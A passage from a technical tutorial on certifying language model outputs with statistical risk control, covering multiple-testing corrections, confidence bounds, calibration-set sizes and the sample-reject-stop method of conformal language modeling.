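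The same method can enforce several limits at once, for example at most 10% miscoverage and at most 30% wrong answers among those returned. For each setting, the developer computes a p-value for each limit and takes the largest. If a setting breaks one of the limits, the largest p-value is at least as big as the one for that limit, so it falls below δ with probability at most δ. Adding limits therefore doesn't require dividing δ further, but a setting must pass every test.

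### What Bonferroni costs

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest rule for the third step. With N settings, the developer certifies those with a p-value of at most δ/N. Each unsafe setting is certified with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any is certified is at most δ. The developer doesn't have to order the settings, and the guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests.

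With 500 questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the allowance shrinks as the list grows.

| Settings tested | Largest p-value that passes | Failures allowed | Allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 34 | 6.8% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 31 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 28 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 22 | 4.4% |

If the developer in the filter example had applied a Bonferroni correction to all 20 possible thresholds, a threshold with 36 failures would no longer pass. The developer would have to deploy a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.80, and users would get larger answer sets.

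The number of allowed failures falls slowly as more settings are tested, because the tail probabilities of the binomial distribution shrink quickly. Going from 1,000 settings to 10,000 lowers the number by only three. A loose bound can lower it more than a long search does. The simple Hoeffding bound allows just 22 failures for a single setting, fewer than the exact binomial allows for 1,000 settings. With the Hoeffding bound and 1,000 settings, a setting with even one failure in 500 would be rejected.

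Testing fewer thresholds keeps the Bonferroni correction small. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 preset thresholds at δ/20 each, equivalent to requiring a Clopper–Pearson bound at confidence 1 − δ/20. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses a binary search that examines at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ thresholds. For n = 500, that is nine thresholds, each tested at δ/9. The Bonferroni argument would justify this division if the nine thresholds were fixed in advance, but a binary search chooses each new threshold based on earlier results, so the argument doesn't cover it as it stands.

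Holm's method certifies every setting that Bonferroni would, and sometimes more, without weakening the guarantee. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The gain is small unless a large part of the list passes.

### Testing in a preset order

Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for each setting instead of dividing it among them. The developer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests them in that order, and stops at the first that does not pass. All the settings before it are certified. In the running example with 1,000 settings, each could pass with up to 38 failures, instead of the 25 allowed when δ is divided.

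The proof is the same as for the single scan. To certify any unsafe setting, the developer must certify the first unsafe setting in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not require the risk to rise steadily along the order. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves this explicitly for a scan over thresholds.

A bad order is therefore safe, but if the first setting fails, the developer certifies nothing, even if the next 999 are excellent. For this reason, the block-diffusion paper uses Holm's method as its main rule. Some of the paper's supposedly cautious settings were slower and riskier than the reference, and one of these near the start could end the sequence of tests early.

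The order must also be chosen without using the calibration results. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which certifies ways of deleting parts of a model's working memory to save space, notes that the guarantee holds only for a single order set in advance. A developer who tries five orders and keeps the one that gets furthest must either correct for that search or collect new data.

The gain from testing thresholds in a fixed order depends on the task. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large improvements over Bonferroni in their experiments, but the difference was slight when the task was to name the objects in photographs while limiting the share of false labels to 50%. With 4,000 calibration images and about 1,000 thresholds, the median number of labels returned was five with Bonferroni and six with a fixed sequence.

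When the data can barely support a certificate, the testing order can determine whether the developer gets one. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* compared the rules in 300 calibration runs. At its main tolerance, Bonferroni never certified a policy, while two orders learned from separate problems did so in only 23 and 22 of the 300 runs. At a tolerance of 0.5%, no order certified a policy.

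A developer who is unsure where the good settings lie can start testing from several points in the list. With 20 starting points, each sequence runs at level δ/20 until a setting fails its test. A setting can then have up to 31 failures and still pass, however many settings the list contains. *I-CALM* uses this multi-start version because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, and Bonferroni ignores that overlap when it divides δ among them.

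Sequential graphical testing is even more flexible. Before testing, the developer divides δ among the settings and draws arrows between them. When a setting passes, its share of δ moves along the arrows to settings that haven't passed yet, which makes their tests easier to pass. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with all of δ and the arrows form a single line.

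### Learning the order from data

A good order is often hard to guess with two or three thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using one part of the calibration data to find an order and the rest to run the tests. The order may depend on the first part in any way, because the two parts are independent.

Pareto testing (Laufer-Goldshtein et al.) uses the first part to shorten the list as well. Suppose the developer wants miscoverage of at most 10% and the smallest possible answer sets.

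1. On the first part of the data, measure the miscoverage and the average set size of every setting.
2. Discard each setting that another beats on both measures. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, where a smaller set always comes with more miscoverage.
3. Sort the frontier by p-value, still using only the first part, so that the settings most likely to pass come first.
4. On the second part, run a fixed-sequence test at the full δ.
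5. Among the certified settings, deploy the one with the smallest sets.

The second step avoids testing settings that no one would deploy. In experiments on speeding up a classifier, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compared Pareto testing with a split that orders all settings by p-value alone and with a form of graphical testing. Pareto testing needed the least computation on all five text classification tasks and at every tolerance they tried. It also came close to the uncorrected baselines, so the guarantee added little computation here, with 3,400 to 10,000 calibration examples per task. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the same method to locating several sound sources at once.

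Learning an order from the data leaves fewer questions for testing. If the developer uses 250 of the 500 questions to find the order, the other 250 allow 16 failures, a rate of 6.4%. Bonferroni on all 500 questions allows 5.0% for 1,000 settings, so splitting the questions is better for a long list. For five settings, Bonferroni allows 6.8%, so the developer would do better not to split. In this example, the two methods allow about the same rate at around 15 settings.

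### Losses that are not 0 or 1

The binomial distribution applies only when each question is scored as a success or a failure, but some losses have values in between. If a question has four correct answers and the returned set misses one, the natural loss is 0.25. The developer then has an average loss instead of a count of failures, and needs a bound that works for averages. Bates and colleagues compare several such bounds for losses between 0 and 1.

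Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest bound and the loosest. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines a sharper version of it with a result by Vidmantas Bentkus, which shows that no loss between 0 and 1 behaves much worse than a yes-or-no loss with the same mean. In the running example, where each answer either fails or doesn't, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would allow 35 failures, compared with 38 for the exact binomial bound. Both Hoeffding bounds hardly improve when losses vary little between questions. If every loss were close to 0.07, for example, a few hundred questions would determine the average very precisely, but these bounds wouldn't reflect that precision. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the measured variance, so they can be much tighter when it is small.

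Betting-based bounds also adapt to the variance and are usually tighter. To test whether the risk could be as high as r, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, question by question, that losses will average less than r. If the risk is r, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer can therefore rule out every r for which the money reached 1/δ, and the smallest of these is the upper bound. Bates and colleagues found in simulations that a bound of this kind, by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, was the tightest for every continuous loss distribution they tried. Bates and colleagues recommend it for all non-binary losses between 0 and 1.

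For binary losses, they recommend the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. In the simulations with these losses, even the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is looser than the exact binomial, beat the betting bound more often than not, especially when the risk or δ was small. This is evidence against Basu's claim that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson.

None of these bounds helps if the loss has no upper limit, as with the financial damage from a wrong answer, because a rare, enormous loss might be missing from any finite calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, a bound valid for every such loss must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer therefore has to cap the loss or assume something about how widely it varies.

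## What the confidence parameter costs

A PAC guarantee requires the failure rate on the calibration set to be below the tolerance by a margin that grows as the confidence parameter δ shrinks. The developer can meet this requirement by accepting fewer failures, collecting more calibration questions or drawing more samples per question. If none of these is possible, the procedure has to abstain.

### A stricter limit on failures

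An expectation-level guarantee also requires a small margin. The usual rule accepts a setting with x failures on n calibration questions if (x + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, which treats the new question as one more failure. Wang and colleagues use this rule to set their filter threshold. With 500 questions and α = 0.1, the rule allows up to 49 failures.

For a PAC guarantee, the limit is the largest x for which Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ x] is at most δ. A normal approximation shows how it depends on δ:

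x/n ≈ α − z √( α(1 − α)/n )

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. It is 1.64 for δ = 0.05, 2.33 for δ = 0.01 and 3.09 for δ = 0.001. The table gives the exact limits for n = 500 and α = 0.1. Its last column gives the weaker tolerance that can be promised if the limit stays at 49 failures.

| Guarantee | Failures allowed | Allowed rate | Approximate rate from the formula | Tolerance if the limit stays at 49 |
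|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-level | 49 | 9.8% | – | 10% on average |
| PAC, δ = 0.05 | 38 | 7.6% | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| PAC, δ = 0.01 | 34 | 6.8% | 6.9% | 13.3% |
| PAC, δ = 0.001 | 29 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 14.6% |

At δ = 0.001, a 30th failure only just misses, with a p-value of 0.0010026.

Most of the reduction in allowed failures comes from requiring confidence at all. The expectation-level limit of 49 failures corresponds to a δ of about 0.48. Reducing δ to 0.05 lowers the limit by 11 failures, but reducing it another fiftyfold, to 0.001, lowers the limit by only nine more. Even a δ of one in a million would allow 20 failures.

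Small differences in δ often have no effect because failures are counted in whole numbers. With these 500 questions, every δ between 0.04 and 0.055 gives the same limit of 38 failures. *Conformal Tradeoffs* likewise notes that different requests can lead to the same threshold.

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. At δ = 0.05, a developer can accept a failure rate of 8.4% with 1,000 questions and 9.5% with 10,000. By the formula, a margin of one percentage point requires about 2,400 questions for δ = 0.05, 4,900 for δ = 0.01 and 8,600 for δ = 0.001.

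*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives calibration sizes for keeping coverage between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is useful to a developer who also wants to avoid needlessly large answer sets. To be 95% confident that coverage is within one percentage point of 90%, the developer needs roughly 3,500 calibration questions, by the normal approximation.

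### How many questions a certificate needs

If the calibration set is too small, even a perfect result does not certify anything. With no failures, the binomial condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the developer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

*Conformal Tradeoffs* derives the same limit from the Beta law. With no failures, an expectation-level guarantee requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

| Tolerance α | Expectation-level | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
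|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so the minimum number of questions is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. Dividing δ by ten adds about 2.3/α questions, or about 22 at a tolerance of 10%. Dividing α by ten multiplies the total by about ten, so reducing δ requires fewer extra questions than reducing α by the same factor.

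Vovk's recipe based on the looser Hoeffding bound works only if the number of questions n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²), where α is the tolerance. For δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 150 questions at a tolerance of 10% and 15,000 at 1%.

The minimum sizes allow no failures. At δ = 0.05, allowing one failure raises the requirement from 29 to 46 questions at a tolerance of 10%, and from 299 to 473 at 1%. Allowing five failures at a tolerance of 10% requires 103 questions.

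A more useful calculation starts from the failure rate the developer expects. Suppose the procedure's true risk is r, which is below α, and the developer wants a 90% chance of getting the certificate. By the normal approximation, the required size is about

n ≈ [ ( z √(α(1 − α)) + 1.28 √(r(1 − r)) ) / (α − r) ]²

where 1.28 is the normal value for a 90% chance. With α = 0.1, this gives:

| True risk r | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
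|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 380 | 580 |
| 8% | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,100 |
| 9% | 7,400 | 11,300 | 16,700 |

Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 slightly more than doubles the number of calibration questions needed in each row. The gap between r and α matters far more, since a procedure with a risk of 9% needs about thirty times as many questions as one with a risk of 5%. A developer who can't collect enough questions should therefore try a better model or a looser tolerance before considering a larger δ.

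Calibration sets can be small even in projects with plenty of data. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) discuss models that stand in for computationally demanding engineering simulations, where one may want a separate guarantee for each region of an aircraft's surface and each region has only a share of the data. They recommend fixing a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then solving the Beta law for the threshold.

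The same problem arises if a developer wants a separate guarantee for each topic. Suppose the 500 questions cover five topics with 100 questions each. At δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each topic can have at most four failures, a rate of 4%, compared with 7.6% for the pooled set. For 95% confidence that all five guarantees hold together, each topic needs δ = 0.01, which lowers the limit to three failures.

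### More samples per question

When the developer can't collect more calibration questions, drawing more samples may bring the failure count below the limit. Suppose there is no filter, the sampling cap is 20, and the developer counts how many of the 500 calibration questions still have no admissible answer after s samples. The counts below are invented, and α is 0.1.

| Samples s | Failures | Expectation-level (limit 49) | δ = 0.05 (limit 38) | δ = 0.01 (limit 34) | δ = 0.001 (limit 29) |
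|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | No | No | No | No |
| 8 | 48 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10 | 42 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 15 | 37 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer deploys the smallest budget that passes. This search needs no Bonferroni correction, because without a filter an extra sample cannot turn a success into a failure.

The expectation-level rule requires 8 samples per question, while the PAC guarantee requires 15 at δ = 0.05 and 20 at δ = 0.01. For 10,000 new questions, the totals are 80,000, 150,000 and 200,000 samples. The PAC guarantee at δ = 0.05 nearly doubles the number of samples, even though it lowers the limit by only 11 failures.

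Higher confidence requires this many extra samples because their returns diminish. Going from 5 to 8 samples removes 13 failures, but going from 15 to 20 removes only three. By then, most of the remaining failures are questions that the model rarely answers correctly.

Using more calibration questions can reduce the number of samples needed for each new question. If the developer had 2,000 calibration questions and the failure rates stayed the same, a budget of 10 samples would give 168 failures. That is below the limit of 177 for δ = 0.05, and it would also pass at δ = 0.01. Each new question would then need 10 samples instead of the 15 required with the smaller calibration set at δ = 0.05.

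At the cap of 20 samples per question, the 1,500 additional calibration questions would require 30,000 samples, which the saving would offset after 6,000 new questions. This ignores the cost of obtaining reference answers, which may well be larger.

### When no budget passes

At δ = 0.001, none of the budgets in the table passes, so the developer has to abstain on the whole task. The observed failure rate with 20 samples is 6.8%, below the 10% tolerance, but 500 questions don't provide enough evidence for 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 questions and the same failure rate, there would be 68 failures, below the limit of 71, so the procedure could go ahead.

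This kind of abstention can therefore mean rejecting a procedure that meets its tolerance. Suppose the true risk at the cap is 7% and there are 500 calibration questions. The expectation-level rule would reject the procedure for fewer than 1% of calibration sets. The PAC rule would reject it for about a quarter at δ = 0.05, just over half at δ = 0.01 and about five in six at δ = 0.001.

Quach and colleagues' method also abstains on the whole task if no combination of thresholds passes. Shahrokhi and colleagues' method instead predicts how many samples each question needs and abstains on questions where that number exceeds the cap. A stricter guarantee raises the predicted numbers and pushes more questions over the cap, but the system can still answer the others.

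### Running a conformal method at a lower level

A developer can turn split conformal prediction into a PAC method by running it at a level α₀ below the real tolerance.

1. Find the largest x for which Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ x] ≤ δ.
2. Run the ordinary conformal method at the level α₀ = (x + 1)/(n + 1).

At this level, the conformal rule allows exactly x failures. For n = 500, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, x is 38 and the level is 39/501, or 0.0778. If even x = 0 does not meet the condition in the first step, the calibration set is too small.

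Shahrokhi and colleagues needed this conversion to compare their method with Quach and colleagues' method. They searched a grid of levels for ones that satisfied δ = 0.05. The table compares their published levels for α = 0.1 with the exact levels.

| Data set | Calibration questions | Published level | Exact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 113 | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 200 | 0.0594 | 0.0647 |
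| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 0.0662 | 0.0725 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,250 | 0.0814 | 0.0863 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 4,486 | 0.0900 | 0.0927 |

With 113 questions, the conformal method has to run at about half the nominal tolerance. With 4,486 it loses less than a tenth.

The published levels are safe but mostly stricter than necessary, apparently because the grid was coarse. On MATH, the published level allows 100 failures, while the exact level allows 107. Shahrokhi and colleagues put their own method at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. The algorithm in *Conformal Tradeoffs* avoids the unnecessary strictness by checking every threshold position and keeping the least cautious one that satisfies the condition.

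The conversion relies on the Beta law, so it works for split conformal prediction but not for every method with an expectation-level guarantee. With Markov's inequality alone, the developer would have to run at level αδ, which is 0.005 here instead of 0.0778.

The converted guarantee concerns the true risk, but a short run of new questions can still go badly by chance. *Conformal Tradeoffs* also gives a guarantee for the next m questions, which accounts for the randomness of both those questions and the calibration set. A developer with 500 calibration questions can accept up to 40 failures among them and be 90% confident that the true risk is at most 10%, but only 33 to be 90% confident that at most ten of the next 100 questions fail. A client who will judge the system on its first hundred answers is therefore asking for a stronger guarantee than the usual PAC one.

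### Choosing δ and the size of the calibration set

The developer should choose the tolerance before δ, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and accounts for most of the calibration examples needed. The right δ depends on what happens if the whole deployment does worse than promised. If the developer would notice within a week and could recalibrate, a δ of 0.05 or even 0.1 may be enough. If nobody will check the answers, or if many certificates have to hold at once, a much smaller δ is better.

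A single threshold satisfies many guarantees, so it also helps to ask how large an overshoot would be serious. In the example with 500 questions, a limit of 38 failures gives a 3.9% chance that the risk exceeds 10%, but only about a 0.1% chance that it exceeds 12%. If a risk of 11% would be a nuisance but 12% would be a disaster, δ = 0.05 at a tolerance of 10% already gives strong protection against the disaster.

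To choose n, the developer can estimate the failure rate at the sampling cap on a small pilot set, then put that estimate into the formula for a 90% chance of certification. If the estimate is close to α, the developer may want to repeat the calculation with a somewhat higher rate, because the required n rises steeply as the failure rate approaches α. If the true rate is above α, more calibration questions won't help. Any pilot questions used to decide which settings to test should stay out of the final calibration set.

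In published work, δ = 0.05 is mostly a convention. Wang and colleagues keep it fixed while they vary the tolerance, and Shahrokhi and colleagues do the same for tolerances from 10% to 50%. Setting δ equal to α is no better justified, because the two measure different things.

Setting α and δ equal can also make the failure limit unnecessarily strict. Suppose a developer wants the average risk to be at most 10% and knows only that the procedure has a PAC guarantee. By Hulsman's formula, α + δ − αδ must be at most 0.1. If α and δ are equal, both have to be about 0.051, and with 500 questions the limit is 17 failures. With α = 0.09 and δ = 0.0109, the bound on the average is the same, but the limit is 30. It is better to give most of the allowance to α because lowering δ reduces the limit only slightly.

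## Conformal language modeling: sample, reject, stop

The budget examples so far use the same number of samples for every question. A system could use fewer by stopping early on questions where its answers already look good. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* calibrates such a stopping rule together with two rules for rejecting samples.

### The algorithm

For each new question, the procedure starts with an empty set and repeats five steps.

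1. Draw an answer from the language model.
2. Compute the answer's quality score. If it is below the quality threshold, reject the answer and return to step 1.
3. Compare the answer with those already in the set. If it is more similar to any of them than the similarity threshold allows, reject it and return to step 1.
4. Add the answer to the set.
5. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. If it reaches the stopping threshold, return the set. Otherwise return to step 1.

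Rejected answers count towards the sampling cap. When the procedure reaches the cap, it returns the current set, even if the set is empty or its confidence is still low.

Quach and colleagues use the model's probability for an answer, adjusted for length, as its quality score. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.8, the raw probability is about 0.000014 and the adjusted score is 0.052. They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

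In one example from "Conformal Language Modeling", the model writes reports on a chest X-ray. The confidence of the set of reports is the sum of their quality scores, and the stopping threshold from calibration is 0.000282.

| Report | Quality score | Sum so far | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000145 | 0.0000145 | No |
| 2 | 0.0000198 | 0.0000343 | No |
| 3 | 0.00536 | 0.00539 | Yes |

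The procedure stopped after the third report, and the set counted as a success. For another X-ray, the sum was 0.000255 after four reports, just short of the threshold, and 0.000724 after five, so the procedure stopped, although none of the five reports was admissible. Failures like this one were expected because both examples used a tolerance of 70%, which is far too high for clinical use.

### When to stop

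If every draw for every question were admissible with the same known probability p, a simple calculation would give the number of samples. All k draws fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most α when

k ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For α = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the right-hand side is 6.5, so seven samples are enough. For p = 0.1, the procedure would need 22 samples, above the cap of 20. Quach and colleagues present this as a toy example, since p is unknown in practice. Their method instead uses set scores based on the samples.

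- **First-K** counts the answers in the set and rejects nothing, so every question gets the same number of samples. A variant adds rejection but still counts all the samples drawn.
- **Max** takes the highest quality score in the set. The procedure stops as soon as it finds one answer that looks good enough.
- **Sum** adds up the quality scores, so several mediocre answers can also end the search.

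With Sum, loosening the quality threshold can increase the miscoverage risk. Suppose the stopping threshold is 0.5, the first four answers score 0.15, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.30, and only the fourth is correct. If the quality threshold is low, the first three answers enter the set, their scores sum to 0.53, and the procedure stops before it samples the correct answer. A quality threshold of 0.25 would reject those three, and the correct answer would enter the set. Because the risk can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, a single scan from loose to strict would not be valid.

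### Certifying the three thresholds

The guarantee has the PAC form, with D as the calibration set:

Pr[ Pr(the returned set contains an admissible answer | D) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A setting now consists of three thresholds. For each calibration question, the developer can sample once up to the cap, apply the admission function to every answer, and then replay the algorithm on those answers under every setting. The loss for a question is 1 if the resulting set contains no admissible answer and 0 otherwise. The sum of these losses is the setting's failure count, which is used to compute the usual binomial p-value.

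A grid with 100 values for each threshold has a million settings. Quach and colleagues search it with Pareto testing.

Several settings may pass. Among them, the method chooses the one with the lowest average of

0.5 × (answers in the set) + 0.5 × (excess samples / samples drawn).

Excess samples are those drawn after the first admissible answer. If the procedure drew eight samples, kept four and found the first admissible answer on the third draw, the excess share is 5/8 and the question contributes 2.31. Set size usually affects this total more than the excess share does, despite the equal weights, because each answer in the set adds 0.5 while the entire excess share adds less than 0.5. A developer who pays for every model call may want to change the weights, and doing so doesn't affect the guarantee.

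If no setting passes, the method abstains on the whole task. The failed test doesn't show which questions would be safe to answer, because the same thresholds apply to every question and the certificate would have covered the average over all questions.

### Marking the reliable statements

A long answer can be wrong as a whole and still contain correct statements. The set guarantee doesn't tell the user which ones they are, so Quach and colleagues add a second calibration. The procedure splits every answer in the set into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and highlights those that score at least γ. The guarantee is

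Pr[ Pr(every highlighted sentence is correct | D) ≥ 1 − α′ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where α′ is a separate tolerance. The loss for a question is 1 if the procedure highlights even one wrong sentence. Highlighting nothing counts as a success, so a high enough γ has no risk, and this calibration can avoid abstaining on the whole task if the list includes such a value. Among the certified values of γ, the method chooses the one that highlights the most sentences on average.

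The developer calibrates γ on all 20 samples for each question, although the returned set usually contains fewer. This is cautious, because any wrong sentence highlighted in the smaller set would also be highlighted among the 20. γ also stays valid if the developer later changes the three thresholds for the set but keeps the cap the same.

Each guarantee fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, so at least one fails for at most 2δ of them, and both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is true even if the developer uses the same questions for both calibrations, because the argument doesn't require independence. With δ = 0.05, the joint confidence is 90%, so a developer who wants 95% should use 0.025 for each. The two tolerances also add up, so with α = α′ = 0.1, up to 20% of new questions may have either a set without an admissible answer or a wrong highlighted sentence.

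The highlighting can be useful even when a summary is inadmissible. For a news story about boat debris, the procedure drew 19 summaries from the model and kept eight, of which only the last was admissible. It highlighted the main point, that the debris found off Oregon might come from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, in several of the inadmissible summaries as well.

The definition of "correct" here is fairly weak. A sentence counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score with some reference sentence is at least 0.4, so "there is pleural effusion" would count as correct if the reference sentence were "there is no pleural effusion".

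Highlighting or extracting sentences can also leave the user with fragments, which is a problem when the statements depend on each other, as in a proof. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, raise this objection to methods that delete doubtful claims from a finished answer. They instead calibrate which complete answers the system may return. Another language model scores each claim given the earlier ones, and the product of these scores has to reach a threshold. For example, five claims that score 0.95 each have a product of about 0.77. The system samples from the answers that pass, plus an explicit refusal that always passes. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this gave more useful answers than deleting claims at the same target error rate. The guarantee is expectation-level and covers a system that picks from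 a finite batch of sampled answers. For sampling from the model's full distribution, the paper shows only that the risk and the finite-batch risk converge as the number of samples grows.

### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments used three tasks, a cap of 20 samples, and δ = 0.05. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the set scores.

| Task | Model | Admissible if | Questions in the final test of settings |
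|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | All 14 labels match the radiologist's report | About 3,100 |
| News summaries | T5-XL | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 with a human summary | About 1,500 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B, with 32 solved examples in the prompt | Exact match after normalization | About 2,900 |

Quach and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In each trial, they randomly assigned 10% of the available questions to finding the Pareto frontier, 20% to testing the settings on it and 70% to measuring the results.

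The average loss stayed at or below the target at every tolerance. For the scores that use the model's probabilities, it was only slightly below, so the procedure was not overly cautious. This is consistent with the size of the calibration sets. By the normal approximation, a setting can pass at a tolerance of 30% with a failure rate of about 28% to 29% in all three tasks. The average doesn't test δ directly. A direct test would count the trials in which the risk exceeded the tolerance, which should be at most about five in 100. The proof doesn't depend on this test, but it would be a good way to catch a programming error.

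To compare set sizes, Quach and colleagues averaged them over all tolerances that were achievable but not trivial. On TriviaQA, Max and Sum produced sets less than half as large on average as First-K's. Trivia answers are short and often repeat, so rejecting duplicates helps a lot, and the model's probability is apparently a good guide to which answers are right. On the two tasks with longer texts, First-K's sets were competitive in size with those of Max and Sum.

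Max was the best score for avoiding excess samples. First-K with rejection produced sets about as small as the other methods with rejection, but it drew more excess samples. Rejection makes the sets smaller, but saving samples requires a stopping rule that depends on answer quality.

Calibration can also set a threshold so low that its rule never rejects anything. In the published news examples, the quality threshold was minus infinity, so the procedure rejected summaries only for being too similar. This was the reason for all 11 rejections in the boat story.

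### The lowest achievable tolerance

The sampling cap limits how low the tolerance α can be set. If 12% of questions have no admissible answer among 20 samples, a cap of 20 rules out any α below 12%. A tolerance can also be too high to be useful. If the first sample is wrong for 40% of questions, the system could meet any tolerance above 40% by always returning the first sample. Quach and colleagues recommend choosing the cap on separate development data, based on how many samples one is willing to draw in the worst case.

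The risk of a setting has two parts:

risk = Pr(no admissible answer within the cap) + Pr(there is one, but the set misses it).

The second part includes questions where the procedure stops too early or rejects the right answer. The similarity rule can reject a right answer as easily as the quality rule can. Two X-ray reports that differ by a single "no" are nearly identical in wording, so if the wrong one is sampled first, the procedure may reject the right one as a duplicate. If the floor is 12% and the set misses a sampled admissible answer for another 5% of questions, the risk is 17%, and α must be somewhat higher to leave room for the confidence margin.

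Shahrokhi and colleagues observed a gap of this kind with GPT-4o-mini on the MATH benchmark. With 25 samples the floor is about 15%, but the method of Quach and colleagues always abstained at tolerances below 20% and still abstained sometimes until the tolerance reached 25%. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap to correct answers that the method rejected.

The confidence margin alone can't explain it. By the normal approximation, a setting that rejects nothing and always draws 25 samples would pass at a tolerance of 20% about 95% of the time, even if the developer tested it on only half of the 1,250 calibration problems. The settings the search actually tested must have been losing correct answers, so it seems wise to include a setting without rejection or early stopping in the list and to test it early.

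Getting below the floor requires allowing uninformative answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label, "everything else", for all answers the model has not produced. A set with this label always counts as a success but tells the user nothing. The developer can therefore get a guarantee at any tolerance, with uninformative answers on some questions rather than on the whole task.

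The method decides when the label is necessary by estimating the total probability of the unseen answers. The estimate is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. In the Sinclair Lewis example, after grouping by meaning, only Eugene O'Neill appears exactly once in the ten samples, so the estimate is 0.1.

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Noorani and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage with the same average number of samples for each method. Their sets needed the label for 16% of problems, compared with 70% for the method of Quach and colleagues when the label was added to it. Part of this difference comes from the type of guarantee, because each method had only 150 calibration problems. If all 150 are used in the final test, a PAC guarantee at δ = 0.05 allows two failures, while an expectation-level guarantee allows six.

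### Later uses and a cheaper calibration

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the three-threshold method outside ordinary question answering, to a language model that configures a mobile phone network. An operator can ask what report the system would have given for a different request. The system simulates several possible reports and returns a set that should contain one close to the truth. The thresholds, the Max score, the binomial p-values and the abstention rule all come from Quach and colleagues.

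Over 50 random splits of the data, the average loss closely followed the target, and the method wasted fewer samples than fixed budgets of one to ten at the same average set size. But the calibration set had only 150 cases, so at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, even a single setting chosen in advance could fail on at most eight of them (5.3%) and still pass.

In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) use the method to translate spatial puzzles into logic programs, which a separate solver runs. They calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on 500 puzzles that require one to five steps of reasoning. Accuracy on one-step puzzles was 80%, compared with 45% for a baseline that generated a single program. Some of this gain may come from having several attempts. On 15-step puzzles, which were outside the calibration range, accuracy was 0.5%.

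The admission function in this study checks only whether the solver can parse the program, so the guarantee is only that the set probably contains a program with valid syntax. The accuracy figures are a separate empirical result. A developer who wants a guarantee of correct solutions would have to run each program during calibration and compare its answer with the known one.

Calibration can take a lot of work when people have to judge the answers. The method needs a verdict on every sample up to the cap, so 500 questions with 20 samples each require 10,000 judgements. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number by calibrating one step at a time. The first step generates a set, the second filters it for quality and the third filters it for diversity (the two filters can also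 run in the opposite order). Each step needs only the position of the first admissible answer, so a judge can stop after finding it.

The final set succeeds if the first step produces an admissible answer and neither filter removes the last admissible answer. The probability of success is therefore the product of three conditional probabilities, so if each step fails 3.45% of the time, the total risk is 10%. Since each step has a single threshold, ordinary conformal prediction can set it without searching a three-dimensional grid. However, the resulting guarantee holds in expectation and is not a PAC guarantee.

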